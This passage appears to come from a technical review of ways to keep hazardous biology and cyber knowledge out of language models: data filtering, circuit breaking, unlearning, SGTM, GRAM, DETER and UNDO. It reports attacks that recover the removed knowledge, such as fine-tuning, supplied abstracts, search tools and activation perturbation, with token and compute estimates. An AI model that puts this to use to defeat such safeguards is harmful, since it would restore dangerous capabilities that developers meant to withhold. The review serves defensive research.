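O'Brien and colleagues tested how well their biology models use supplied text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and non-experts would find hard, but that anyone could answer easily after reading the abstract. The models saw only the questions in the closed-book version of the test, and the abstracts as well in the open-book version.

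The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered baseline. Filtering had kept facts out of the weights, but the models had still learned how to read scientific prose from the rest of their training data. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text, did make the models worse at using the abstracts, presumably because the abstracts are hazardous text.

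*UnUnlearning* (2024) had already argued that a model can regain unlearned knowledge from text it is given, even after exact unlearning, which amounts to perfect filtering. A perfectly filtered model would pass Deeb and Roger's strict test for removal, but it could still answer from a passage that states the missing facts. *UnUnlearning* concludes that developers also need to screen content while the model is in use, though users can switch that screening off if the model's weights are open.

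For a closed model, this ability to use information it reads can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter knowledge with both harmful and harmless uses out of the training data, then connect the model to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users.

Chemistry has no counterpart to the open-book result. Two enantiomers can affect each other's solubility, as they do in thalidomide, but a molecule's mirror image does not convert it, and it keeps its form unless something racemises it. A closer comparison would be a patient who takes a drug containing only one enantiomer and then takes the other from a second bottle. The first bottle is still pure, but the patient's blood now contains both enantiomers.

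### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, so O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the filtered models. With both defenses, the models resisted answering the open-book questions, which filtering alone could not achieve.

When the prompt included 16 solved questions, filtering alone resisted the attack less well than circuit breaking alone, but the two combined resisted it. Against prompts optimised by an algorithm, filtering alone did better on average than circuit breaking.

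O'Brien and colleagues also disturbed the models' internal activity in ways optimised to produce correct answers. This was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the test scored each answer separately. They suspect that the disturbance improved the models' multiple-choice test-taking and did not uncover hidden knowledge. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models more resistant to this attack too.

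These results support the prediction from chemistry that a combination works better than filtering alone, but for a different reason. Monsanto's crystallisation removed more of the same impurity that remained after its catalytic step, whereas circuit breaking helped most clearly when the model was using supplied text rather than leftover knowledge. The experiment is a poor test of the other prediction from chemistry, that unlearning would damage a filtered model less than an unfiltered one, because circuit breaking did little general damage to either.

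No combination of defenses withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied it with text, probably because retraining disables the circuit breaking and the supplied abstract then provides the facts. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model. If it does the same in a filtered model, an attacker who can look up one passage at a time might not need a collection of hazardous training text, which would weaken the best argument for filtering open-weight models.

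### Models with search tools

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as web search, and act on the results over many steps. It can find the passage without the user's help. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much unlearned knowledge this restores. They made a Qwen model with 4 billion weights unlearn facts about public figures, then tested it with and without tools. The scores below are roughly the percentage of the reference answer that the model reproduced, so lower is better. The last column shows the effect of further training the model not to look up the forgotten facts.

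| Unlearning method | Without tools | With tools | With tools, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 74.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 51.1 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Refusal training | 42.9 | 67.5 | 52.2 |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |

With tools, every unlearned model scored higher than the original model did without them. Tools also raised the original model's score, and the unlearned models still trailed it. The gap shrank from 13.1 points to 6.0 for NPO and roughly halved for refusal training, but grew slightly for the other two methods. Unlearning therefore still had some effect on agents, though not enough to keep the facts from a user with a search tool. In a similar test on copyrighted books, NPO lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it back to 29.8.

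For the extra training, Chen and colleagues placed the model in simulated environments with tools and scored everything it did. It gained 1 point for a safe refusal, lost half a point for a risky search that exposed nothing, and lost 2 points for revealing the answer. Separate rewards encouraged it to use tools normally on permitted questions. After this training, the NPO model with tools scored 47.5, still a little above its score without tools. Its score on neighbouring facts, which it should have kept, fell from 60.6 to 55.8.

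The extra training teaches the model not to look for something, a tendency much like refusal. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the prompts and tools but does not retrain the model. If the weights are open, anyone could retrain the model, which would probably undo this safeguard as it does others.

Agents may also keep notes from one session to the next. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, describe how a fact from a conversation can end up in a summary, a user profile and a searchable index, so that deleting the original record leaves copies behind. A passage that a filtered model reads once could therefore remain available to it without any change to the weights. They define how recoverable some knowledge is by the worst case over all such routes:

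$$\text{Rec} = \sup_{c,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[S\big(\tau(x; c, \alpha)\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a question about the removed knowledge, $c$ is the setting (the model alone, with memory or with tools), and $\alpha$ is the user's way of prompting. $\tau$ is the record of everything the agent does, and $S$ scores how much of the removed knowledge appears in that record. $\sup$ means the highest value over all settings and ways of prompting. If supplied text is one of the permitted settings, the filtered biology models do badly by this measure, however low their closed-book scores are.

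Chen and colleagues tested unlearned models, but a filtered model might be worse at searching because it has learned less about what to look for. Casper and colleagues point out that experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their field on the web. The same could be true of language models, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large ones. If it is, filtering would offer some protection even against users with search tools. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their published models to follow instructions or act as agents, so those models are not well suited to such a test.

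### Whether the user needs the model

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model adds little. Their open-book test fits this reply well, because anyone who had found the abstract would hardly need a model to read it.

The reply is weaker when finding the text is only a small part of the work. Someone may not know what to search for, or may find forty papers that use different terms and disagree with one another. An agent can compare the papers, write code based on them and revise the code when it fails.

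Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a harmless example. The company's AI model built a simulator of human walking from a freely available anatomical model of the human body. Over 167 rounds, it analysed experiments, diagnosed problems and adjusted the controller, until a simulated person who had been collapsing within seconds could walk for 11.2 seconds. Few people could have done this work starting from the same anatomical model.

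When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to estimate the worst an attacker could do in biology, it trained the model to browse the web, because its earlier research had found that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. That finding compares models with and without browsing, but testing the reply from O'Brien and colleagues would require comparing people who have only a search tool with people who also have a filtered model. The reply probably holds for a question that one page answers but not for a long project. Filtering would still help in a long project if an agent's lack of background knowledge made it choose poor sources or miss errors in them.

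### Learning from fragments

A filter can fail because of text it leaves in the training data, as well as text a user later gives the model. GPT-2's French, for example, came from phrases left in English documents. Rathi and Radford quote one of those documents, in which an English speaker adds, "like they say in French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile". A filter that sorts whole documents by language would keep that document.

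Rathi and Radford also cite research that estimated how much each training token affects what a model writes. The influence varied substantially between tokens in the same document. A short passage in a mostly harmless document can therefore matter more than the document's overall subject suggests.

The keyword filter in the biology experiment kept documents with only one listed term, so it must have left many fragments of this kind. Judging by the strongly filtered model's scores, these fragments were not enough to teach a model of that size the facts in the exam.

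French may be unusually easy to learn from fragments, because the same common words and grammar recur in text on unrelated subjects. A stray sentence about one virus, by contrast, teaches little about another. If so, fragments are more likely to teach a general skill than a set of separate facts, and a developer needs a stricter filter to remove the skill than to remove the facts.

### Inferring what the filter removed

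A model might also work out a missing fact from other facts. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports five experiments on this. In one, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and "City 50337", an invented name for Paris. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle around the known one, so no single document was enough to identify Paris. The documents together were enough, because circles around three known cities usually meet at only one point.

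For each of five hidden cities, the researchers used 5,045 examples, which included only known cities at least 2,000 km away and had noise added to the distances. The fine-tuned models could then name the hidden city or its country, or say what people eat there, more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. They did this without writing out their reasoning step by step, so nobody reading their output would have seen the inference.

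When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. It therefore seems to have identified the cities during training, not when asked about them. In other experiments, models estimated how often a biased coin lands heads after training on single flips, and wrote out the definition of a function after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

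This falls short of reconstructing hazardous knowledge. GPT-3.5's training data already included a great deal about Paris, so the model only had to connect a new name to the city, whereas a filtered model would have to infer something missing from its training data. GPT-3.5 also had thousands of examples that all pointed to the same answer. Even then the results were unreliable, and the model never learned some of the functions.

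The trend is less reassuring, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, and both models are now old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related findings, including that models can describe a behaviour they have learned from examples without being given a description of it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter.

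It is harder to prevent a model from inferring filtered information than from learning it in text the filter missed, because better filtering does not stop inference. The model would reason from facts in the retain domain, which also includes the ability to reason. A developer could remove those as well, but the model would be less useful. Chemistry differs here because the wanted enantiomer in a flask does not supply the parts for making the unwanted one.

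### Evidence from larger models

Two released reasoning models offer some evidence, though neither gives a clean test. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose biology data it had not cut in the same way. After OpenAI trained both to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

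OpenAI concluded that filtering had not brought easy gains. However, the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology text, and half of a large body of text may still contain most of the important facts many times. So the result does not show that gpt-oss inferred anything that was missing from its data.

The other model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments but preserved general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It missed about twice as many points as that version but still outperformed the previous Kimi model.

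The remaining ability could come from general coding skill, since a model that can find and fix ordinary bugs has many of the skills needed to find a security flaw. But Moonshot AI describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If K3's pretraining data included material on hacking, some of K3.1 Pro's ability may come from recalling that material, not from inference. To separate recall from inference, a developer would have to pretrain a model of similar ability without that material and give it the same test.

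## Methods that separate capabilities during training or rebuild the weights

A filter has to remove hazardous text before the model trains on it, and unlearning starts only after the knowledge has spread through the weights. Three newer methods, SGTM, GRAM and DETER, work during pretraining. A fourth, UNDO, partly randomises the weights of a finished model and then trains them again. Ordinary filtering resembles chiral pool synthesis because it changes only the starting material, while the three pretraining methods change the process, as a selective catalyst does.

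### Reserving weights for the forget domain

In ordinary training, any document can change any weight. In gradient routing, a technique from 2024, the developer reserves some weights for the forget domain, lets text on that subject change only those weights, and deletes them after training. For each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which lists how much each weight should change. The developer can stop a batch from changing a weight by setting that weight's entry to zero.

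Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Their largest model had 254 million weights. Each of its layers contained 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 4,096 MLP units, which process each token separately. The researchers reserved one head and 64 units per layer, then treated the training text in three ways.

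| Training text | Reserved weights while the model predicts | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as retain domain | Off | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | On | All weights |

Switching off the reserved weights for some of the retain text forces the rest of the model to work without them. Otherwise, general abilities could depend on weights that the developer will later delete.

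The original form of gradient routing blocked the training signal on its way back through the layers. This disturbed the updates to other weights and still let hazardous text change some weights that the developer would keep. SGTM lets the signal pass normally, then sets the unwanted changes to zero. When Shilov and colleagues tried the original form on the same task, it did much worse than SGTM, finishing training with losses that a filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through training.

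GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, adds new parts to the network for each restricted subject. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, place several small modules beside the main MLP in every layer. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The main MLP is always on. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is on too and always changes, while the rest of the model changes only with a set probability, one half in the main experiments. When it trains on general text, a randomly chosen module is on one time in five, so that the model learns to work with or without modules. To remove virology, the developer deletes its module.

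Half of the virology batches also change the part of the model that the developer keeps, but the module is on at the same time and can supply much of the specialist knowledge. This reduces the pressure on the rest of the model to learn it. Roland and colleagues tested different probabilities of allowing these changes on a set of children's stories, with a few story topics as the forget domain. They score a model by its compute ratio, the share of the unfiltered baseline's training compute that the baseline needs to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means that the model matches the fully trained baseline. Raising the probability from zero to one raised the ratio on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89 and on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97. A developer therefore has to choose between cleaner removal and a slightly better general model.

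### Text that nobody labelled

The main argument for these methods is that they tolerate missing labels. If a filter overlooks a virology paper, the model trains on it, and whatever it learns stays in the weights. With SGTM or GRAM, an unlabelled paper can also change the weights that the developer will keep, so it is not obvious that these methods should do better than filtering.

Roland and colleagues tested this by withholding half of the labels when training models with 400 million weights. The forget domain consisted of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Filtering treated all unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM switched on every module for this text and let every weight change.

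| Method, with half the labels missing | Compute ratio, removed subjects | Compute ratio, general text |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |

GRAM removed much more of the restricted knowledge, and general damage cannot explain the difference, because the ratio on general text fell by only 0.03. The proposed explanation is called absorption. Training on labelled virology papers makes the virology module respond to virology, so its units are also active on unlabelled virology papers. The change to a unit's outgoing weights is proportional to its activity, so the module learns a large share of the content of those papers and responds more strongly to later ones. Deleting the module then also removes knowledge learned from the unlabelled papers.

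Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, then measured how strongly new stories would change each group of weights if no rule restricted the changes. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved ones and English stories mostly changed the others, which fits the absorption explanation. However, the weights outside the reserved group responded only slightly less to Spanish than to English, and this difference seems too small to explain how well the method worked. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. Roland and colleagues still treat absorption as a hypothesis for GRAM.

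The Spanish experiment also gives a way to measure how much knowledge gets past the method:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{forget tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled forget tokens in training}}.$$

When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of these two token counts, or 0.7%. A filter has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. To match this result, a filter could have missed only about 0.13% of the Spanish text.

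Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, and in the largest model it stayed at or below 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. This is encouraging because a filter probably has to become more accurate as models learn more from each example. But all these models are tiny, and Spanish is an easy case because its vocabulary and grammar set it apart from English in almost every sentence, whereas a virology paper shares most of its words with harmless biology.

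The first prediction from chemistry was that the less accurately a developer can tell the two domains apart, the more of the retain domain they will lose for the same removal. This holds for filters, but these experiments weaken it for gradient routing, which needs only enough labels to start the separation. Similarly, when a conglomerate crystallises, a growing crystal takes up molecules of its own form without anyone sorting them.

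### Damage to the retain domain

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on real labelling errors by training their largest model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic, so an article labelled medicine could still contain a lot of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

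| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Measured by compute slowdown, the weak filter made the model about 20 times slower at learning biology, and SGTM made it about 100 times slower. The filtered models did better than the baseline on general subjects because they used the same compute on less biology and more of everything else. SGTM uses compute to train on biology articles and then removes most of what the model learned from them.

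SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to the neighbouring subjects. It also removed more biology than the weak filter but did far more damage to medicine and chemistry, so that comparison is less clear. Shilov and colleagues address this by comparing models throughout training. Whenever an SGTM model and a filtered model had the same loss on the neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model had the higher loss on biology. A developer who can do the extra training therefore gets a better separation. A second experiment, with military subjects as the forget domain, had similar results.

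Perfect labels remove most of this advantage. In the Spanish experiments, when filtering caught every Spanish story, it removed the model's Spanish as well as SGTM did and usually preserved its English better. SGTM is therefore useful mainly where the labels are poor, as they are for real hazards. The keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues used on biology was right about fewer than half of the test documents it flagged.

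With complete labels, GRAM also nearly matched filtering. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens of each restricted subject. The general text included ordinary research papers, so that a model would learn their style even without the virology module. This avoids a problem with the PubMed experiments, in which a model may seem to learn medicine when it is learning the style of journal articles. Switching on the virology module raised the compute ratio for virology to about 0.98 without worsening performance on general text.

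GRAM's advantage is that one training run yields several models. A company that wanted a general version and four others, each with one restricted subject, would have to train five filtered models, while GRAM needs about the same compute as one. The four modules also work in any combination, which gives 16 possible versions. Having several versions matters most to a company that serves different customers from its own computers. GRAM saves no training compute for a developer who only wants to publish one safe model, since filtering also takes a single run.

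A simpler method did nearly as well when every document had a label. It trains a filtered model first and then a small add-on for each restricted subject. The add-ons worked less well together than GRAM's modules. With half the labels missing, the method was no better than filtering, at 0.85.

SGTM can also produce two versions of a model, but the full Wikipedia model, before deletion, was so bad at biology that an unfiltered model could have matched it with 85% less compute. This was probably because so few weights had been free to learn the subject. Looser rules and more reserved units reduced the figure to 30%. With these changes, the figure for biology after deletion was 88%, lower than for either filter.

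### Retraining after the deletion

Deleting weights removes knowledge more convincingly than training a model to give different answers, but copies of the knowledge could remain in the other weights. Shilov and colleagues tested for this by retraining their Wikipedia models on equal parts biology and other text until their loss on biology matched that of the unfiltered baseline.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
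|---|---|
| RMU on the unfiltered model | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM lasted seven times as long as RMU and about as long as filtering. The Wikipedia corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, and the attacker needed about two-thirds as much text, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch. The attacks on medical models needed far less text, perhaps because of the difference in writing style.

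SGTM's model was slightly worse than the filtered ones at general subjects, and this damage might have made it learn more slowly. To check, Shilov and colleagues retrained the filtered models from earlier checkpoints, where their general loss was equally high. In this comparison, SGTM needed about as many steps as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of the knowledge only superficially, but most of the effect remained.

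Roland and colleagues used much shorter attacks. The table gives compute ratios for the removed topics in the children's stories, before and after retraining on 128 short passages from each topic. The figures average five versions, one with none of the four restricted topics and four that each kept one. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give every possible token equal probability on forget text.

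| Method | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM again behaved like filtering, while the unlearned model recovered almost completely. The ratios are high even for filtering because a model trained on other stories can predict most of a story about aliens.

In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, trained on the realistic subjects, both GRAM and filtering removed a larger share of the restricted knowledge as size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general language from any text, whereas a large one also learns the specialist content, which a filtered model cannot get elsewhere. The larger models also seemed to resist retraining better, but this evidence is limited because the attacks did not scale with the training data. Each attack used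 about half a million tokens per subject, which was 1.3% of the virology text in the 800-million-weight run but only about 0.2% in the largest.

The largest GRAM model also kept more virology than it should have when the virology module was on. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients at that size, which made the module learn better than they had accounted for. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above, so the trend in removal is plausible but the exact values for the largest models are uncertain.

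Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM, like filtering, will not stop a model from using text that a user supplies, because the rest of the model can still understand it.

### Training against the forget domain

DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi propose, starts with a filtered corpus and then makes use of the documents that the filter removed. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining, it takes one step of gradient ascent on medical documents. In its simplest form this step is

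$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}},$$

where $\eta$ is the current size of an ordinary training step and $c$ makes the step against medicine larger. They set $c$ to 5 for most models and to 3 for the largest.

The filter and the gradient ascent use different thresholds. The filter removes documents, starting with the most medical, until it has cut 20% of all tokens. This catches about 99% of the medical documents along with many harmless ones. The gradient ascent uses only the top 5%, of which 94% are medical, because training against a harmless document would make the model worse at something useful, while filtering one out only wastes it.

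Gradient ascent on a finished model usually leaves it producing gibberish. DETER puts ordinary training steps between the ascent steps, and these keep restoring the model's general ability. The table shows how many tokens of PubMed articles an attacker then had to train the model on to match the unfiltered baseline's loss.

| Weights | Tokens to undo DETER | Multiple of filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
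| 113 million | 390,000 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 470,000 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

DETER also lasted about 14 times as long as RMU in the largest model. Glarou and Jaggi had applied RMU to the filtered model, so both methods were additions to the same filter. This is a stricter test than comparing DETER with RMU on an ordinary model, which Rathi and Radford found easier to restore than a filtered one.

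The timing seems to matter more than the objective. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to the finished 521-million-weight model, using the same medical documents and a term to protect other knowledge, an attacker needed only 1.06 times as many tokens as for filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times when they used the same objective during pretraining. They do not know why. A model trained against medicine from the start may never organise its other knowledge in a way that makes medicine easy to add, but nobody has yet examined these models' internal activity to find out.

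Modern training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients and use them to adjust each new step. DETER keeps one set of averages for ordinary training and another for the steps meant to make the model worse at medicine. With shared averages, a 224-million-weight model had a medical loss 25 above the baseline's at the end of pretraining, compared with 8 with separate averages. But nearly all of that difference disappeared within a few steps of retraining, and sharing the averages did enormous damage to the model's performance in biology, so the initial medical loss was a misleading way to compare the two versions.

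DETER did moderate damage to other knowledge. In the largest model, it raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 0.59 compared with the unfiltered baseline, closer to the increase from document filtering alone than to the increase from filtering with RMU. On general questions, the loss rose by 0.16, the same as with RMU. The extra steps add about 2% to the compute, and the second set of averages adds a third to a half to the memory needed for training.

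Starting the steps against medicine later, at 60% of pretraining, made the 521-million-weight model slightly more durable, 16 times as durable as with filtering alone, but raised the damage on biology questions from 0.70 to 1.02. Starting early had less of an advantage for smaller models, perhaps because they take longer to form separate representations of medicine and biology.

The figure of 20 measures only loss on PubMed articles. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest model to 16 million tokens and tested it on medical questions. DETER's model still did worse on these than the document-filtered model, but it no longer did worse than the token-filtered one, even though DETER had lasted nine times as long as token filtering by PubMed loss. So DETER's advantage in medical knowledge over token filtering, the better kind of filter, may be temporary.

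Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the largest model. At the efficiency assumed for the attacks on protein models, one H100 chip can process that much text in about half a minute. The result matters if the ratio continues to grow in larger models, or if hazardous text is so scarce that an attacker cannot find 20 times as much.

SGTM did about as well as a filter that removed the same subject from Wikipedia, while DETER did much better than a filter on web text. These results cannot be compared directly because the attacks, baselines and model sizes all differed. Glarou and Jaggi list a comparison with SGTM as future work.

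### Rebuilding the weights

All three of these methods require a new pretraining run. *Distillation robustifies unlearning* starts from a finished model instead. In the paper's experiments, a model trained to imitate a perfectly filtered one relearned the missing subject slowly only if it had started from random weights. The method therefore applies unlearning to one model, then trains a second from random weights to imitate the first model's predictions, a step known as distillation.

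Starting from random weights costs a lot of compute. The researchers therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which randomises the weights only partly. It has three steps:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, such as MaxEnt, to the finished model.
2. Make a damaged copy of the unlearned model.
3. Train the copy to imitate the undamaged unlearned model until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the retain domain, or has gone through the training data once.

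The second step changes the weights according to

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new model, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1. With both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1, the copy starts from scratch. In the experiments $\alpha$ mattered much more than $\beta$, and simply shrinking all the weights, with no noise at all, could also work.

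More damage made the final model harder to retrain but took longer to repair. When the forget domain was Korean, even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably, and resistance rose roughly in line with compute. For multiplication and division, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the unlearning step uses a small sample and the imitation step can use unlabelled text.

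The method needs far fewer labels but only modestly less compute, and 60% of a pretraining run is still very expensive for a frontier developer. The expense is easier to accept for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, because it can add the unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

The result also depends on how well the first step, unlearning, works. On the arithmetic task, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for MaxEnt, and the model distilled from the RMU teacher relearned faster. A student can learn from the small probabilities a teacher assigns as well as from its most likely answer. Suppose a company has two secret laboratories and the developer wants the model to forget one of them. If the teacher is given a harmless sentence about where the company works and assigns some probability to both sites, the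 student can learn both.

UNDO's results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, from which the researchers tried to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests. The treated model resisted retraining better than models that had only undergone unlearning, but its scores on the general exam MMLU were 4.88% lower on average. Other robust unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to retraining and general performance. The researchers attribute the result to too little imitation training, which used text equal to 0.015% of the size of Gemma's original corpus, compared with 20–35% in the smaller experiments. They may be right, but until someone tests a longer run, the evidence that UNDO can match filtering comes from models with about 100 million weights and subjects that are easy to separate.

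### Which methods resemble selective catalysis

SGTM and GRAM act while the model is learning, as a catalyst acts while a molecule forms. A selective catalyst keeps most of the unwanted enantiomer from forming, whereas these methods let the model learn the unwanted subject and control where it is stored. They more closely resemble a chiral auxiliary, as used in the route to ambrisentan. The chemist attaches a group in advance so that the two products will be easy to separate, and then separates them. Similarly, the reserved weights make the separation easy, but the developer still has to carry it out.

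DETER comes closest to selective catalysis, because it makes the unwanted outcome less favourable throughout training and leaves nothing to delete at the end. The likeness is imperfect, since a catalyst works without the unwanted enantiomer, while DETER has to train on hazardous text to suppress it. DETER is more like the reaction Ready describes, in which a second step destroys the unwanted molecule while the first is still making the product. DETER's benefit on top of filtering also supports the prediction that combining methods helps, and supports it far more strongly than the result of adding RMU afterwards.

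In the largest medical models, DETER was far harder to undo than RMU, even though RMU left a higher loss on medical questions. This durability has no parallel in catalysis, because a catalyst affects how much of each enantiomer forms but not how fast the pure product later racemises. Chemists slow racemisation by changing the molecule, for example by replacing hydrogen with deuterium in thalidomide.

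UNDO is a little like recrystallisation, in which a chemist dissolves impure crystals and lets purer ones grow. But recrystallisation reuses the same molecules, while UNDO works because the rebuilt weights learn from another model's predictions, and chemists have no way to make a pure sample by copying how an impure one behaves.

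## What each route costs and when it can be used

In L-DOPA manufacture, resolution wasted more material than asymmetric synthesis. The third prediction from the chemistry was that unlearning would similarly damage a model's other abilities more than filtering would, for the same score on the forget domain.

The prediction that unlearning does more general damage than filtering fits the evidence for some methods but not others. Using RMU to remove biology from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on MMLU, a general exam, by 19.6 points, while O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered a different model's score by 1.7 points. But circuit breaking did about as little general damage as filtering did to the same kind of model, and RepSelect lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.2 points.

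Unlearning also wastes little of the compute spent on training, because hazardous text is a small share of a corpus. In Roland and colleagues' models with 800 million parameters, each restricted subject accounted for about 0.25% of the text, and therefore of the compute in an ordinary training run.

### Compute, labels and lost text

For a model that already exists, unlearning is much cheaper than filtering. RepSelect takes 5 to 20 minutes, which would be less than three chip-hours even on eight chips. Pretraining one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or $62,500 at $4 an hour. A developer who has already pretrained a model and then decides to filter has to pay for pretraining again.

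If the developer filters before the first training run, the only extra compute is for the filter, which used 0.83% of the training compute in O'Brien and colleagues' work. About 70% of that went to building the classifier, which the developer can reuse for later models. The rest went to scanning the corpus, which takes the same compute whatever the model's size, so it becomes a smaller share of training compute as models grow.

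Filtering can take a much larger share of chip time. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the time needed to pretrain one model. The chips were probably underused for much of that time, since the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. A better-organised pipeline should bring the share closer to 0.83%, though a first attempt may not achieve this.

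Testing a filter costs more than running it, because the test requires pretraining both a filtered and an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 compute contract. Stella Biderman, who conceived the study, told Fortune (2025) that such work is rare in public research because it takes so much time and money.

Filtering also requires labelled examples. Chen and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who filtered out text on weapons, had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, classified these best, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Running it over the whole corpus would have been too expensive, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

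Chen and colleagues also tried combining the two classifiers in a two-step filter, but this slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial examples. Cheap labels can therefore mislead a developer about which filter will work, and the developer may find out only after paying for a pretraining run.

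The harmless text that a filter removes is often easy to replace. Chen and colleagues started with a larger pool of documents, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. In the final training phase, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter replaced the documents it removed with others that contained listed keywords but had passed the classifier. This kept the share of scientific text about the same. Replacement is harder when the useful text is scarce or close to the hazard. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

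### Versions for trusted users

A vaccine researcher may need the knowledge that a developer wants to keep from the public. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes filtering as a blunt instrument because each training run produces a model with one fixed set of capabilities. A company that wants one version with advanced virology knowledge and one without has to train two models, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

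Suppose a company wants five versions: a general one, and four that each add virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or specialised code. If one pretraining run costs $C$, then making $N$ versions costs

$$C_{\text{filtering}} = N\,C, \qquad C_{\text{GRAM}} \approx C,$$

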